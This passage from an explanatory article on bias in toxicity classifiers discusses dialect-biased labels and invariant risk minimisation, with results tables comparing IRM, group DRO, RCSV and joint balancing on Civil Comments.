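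But the language models did worst on texts with signs that the author belonged to the group, with F1 scores of at most 0.24. F1 tends to be low when few texts are harmful, because even a moderate number of false alarms then outweighs the correct detections. The templates also came from tweets that Detoxify had scored as highly toxic, so they are harder to classify than typical tweets with these words.

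### When the labels are biased

Weights cannot correct wrong labels. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that raters' labels for tweets were correlated with African-American English. In one dataset, the correlation between the dialect and the label "offensive" was 0.42. A classifier trained on this dataset wrongly classified 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in the dialect as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. It was also about twice as likely to classify other tweets as offensive if they were in African-American English.

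Sap and colleagues had new raters judge 1,351 tweets to find out whether the original raters had misread the dialect. In 42.5% of their judgments, raters given no further information said that a tweet in African-American English could offend someone. The figure was 33.1% for raters told the likely dialect and 30.1% for those asked to consider the author's likely race. About three quarters of the raters were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

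*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) also found that toxicity ratings were strongly associated with raters' identities and beliefs. According to Sabadin and colleagues, raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African-American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

Balancing identity mentions does not address this bias. Balancing dialects instead would reduce the total weight of African-American English tweets labelled toxic. But it would reduce the weight of correctly and incorrectly labelled tweets by the same factor, so the classifier would still learn from the incorrect labels.

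Measured error rates would not reveal these labelling errors either. If raters wrongly labelled a friendly tweet toxic and the classifier flags it, the test counts that as a correct decision. The true false-positive rate may therefore be higher than the measured 46.3%. Developers would have to correct the labels first, for instance by telling raters which dialect a tweet is written in or by recruiting raters who speak it.

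### Learning from a correlation that changes

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) tries to identify misleading cues by comparing several sets of training data, called environments. If the link between a cue and the label varies across environments, the method discourages the classifier from using the cue. It minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + λ · (dRₑ(w · f) / dw)² ], with the derivative taken at w = 1

Here f is the classifier's output in log-odds, Rₑ is its average loss in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if making the outputs slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the loss in any environment.

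In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (2020), Adragna, Creager and colleagues applied IRM to Civil Comments. They built two training environments, where 80% and 90% of comments about an identity were toxic, and a test environment where only 10% were. In each environment, half of the comments were toxic and half mentioned the identity. A mention of the identity adds 1.4 to the log-odds of toxicity in the first training environment and 2.2 in the second, so no single weight on the mention fits both.

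The table compares IRM with ordinary training, both using logistic regression on numerical representations of the comments. The error gap is the average of the false-positive and false-negative gaps.

| Identity | Accuracy, training environments: ordinary | Accuracy, training environments: IRM | Accuracy, reversed link: ordinary | Accuracy, reversed link: IRM | Error gap, reversed link: ordinary | Error gap, reversed link: IRM |
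|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85.3% | 80.6% | 48.2% | 58.1% | 49.6 | 29.8 |
| Muslim | 84.7% | 81.1% | 48.6% | 57.0% | 48.8 | 32.5 |
| LGBTQ | 84.4% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 60.5% | 38.2 | 23.6 |
| Mental illness or learning disability | 83.0% | 80.3% | 63.0% | 62.5% | 26.9 | 25.0 |

IRM reduced the gap for every identity, but large gaps remained. Its accuracy on the reversed data was not far above the 50% expected from guessing, while Adragna and colleagues estimated that a classifier unaffected by the link could reach about 80%. They chose the settings partly by accuracy on the test environment, which a developer could not do for a site with unknown data.

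IRM probably kept comment length as a cue. It classified 62.3% of the reversed data correctly when Adragna and colleagues represented each comment by the sum of its word vectors, which tends to grow with length. When they used the average instead, accuracy was exactly 50%. Length predicted toxicity in both training environments, so IRM would not have discarded it. The researchers warn that length may not predict toxicity on Twitter, which limits the length of posts.

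They did not compare IRM with balancing. Their training data already had identity labels, so they could have given each of the four cells equal weight and removed the link directly.

Later results for IRM are mixed. Koh and colleagues combined IRM and one other penalty method with balanced sampling on Civil Comments, and they attribute IRM's gain over ordinary training to the sampling.

*Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* tested IRM without balanced sampling, on four cells. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) also proposes a method of its own, RCSV, which penalises differences between identity and background comments within each label. The published accuracies give these error rates:

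| Method | False-positive rate, identity | False-positive rate, background | False-negative rate, identity | False-negative rate, background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.9% | 3.4% | 43.7% | 30.6% | 91.1% |
| IRM | 13.7% | 7.0% | 32.2% | 25.1% | 88.1% |
| Group DRO | 11.7% | 7.1% | 34.9% | 22.1% | 88.8% |
| RCSV | 8.2% | 6.9% | 29.4% | 27.6% | 90.2% |

IRM narrowed the false-negative gap from 13.1 to 7.1 points but widened the false-positive gap from 4.5 to 6.7. RCSV reduced both gaps to less than 2 points and lost only 0.9 points of accuracy. This result is promising for penalties applied within each label, but it merges all identities into one group, which could hide differences between them.

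Invariant risk minimization (IRM) did not help when one combination of label and identity was missing from the training data. In two such tests in *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024), its worst-group accuracy was 60.3% and 62.3%, compared with 61.3% and 64.3% for ordinary training. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that a classifier can have almost no invariance penalty and ignore the misleading cues on nearly all the training data, yet behave like an ordinarily trained one when the test data differ enough from the training data.

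### Balancing as a baseline

Joint balancing can still help when it does not equalise errors. On the Amazon reviews, which violate the second condition, it raised worst-group accuracy from 0.09 to 0.40. On the celebrity photographs, whose links arose naturally, it raised worst-group accuracy from 0.31 to 0.67 and roughly halved the error gap, from 0.24 to 0.13. Joint balancing also takes little work, since a developer with identity labels only has to count the comments in each cell. It matched group DRO in the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues.

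The gap that remains can help a developer find the cause. Schrouff and colleagues first pretrained the photo classifier on other images. This raised accuracy but barely changed the gap, so a poor internal representation was probably not the main problem. They then tried a within-label penalty on the original data, but worst-group accuracy stayed poor, so they suspected a further confounder similar to the green cross.

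A developer can look for such a confounder by comparing the harmless comments mentioning identity groups that the balanced classifier flags with those it doesn't. If the flagged comments are shorter or concentrate on one topic, the weights should account for that feature. If they contain reclaimed slurs, the developer needs more examples of harmless use. If they are in a particular dialect, raters who know that dialect should check the labels.
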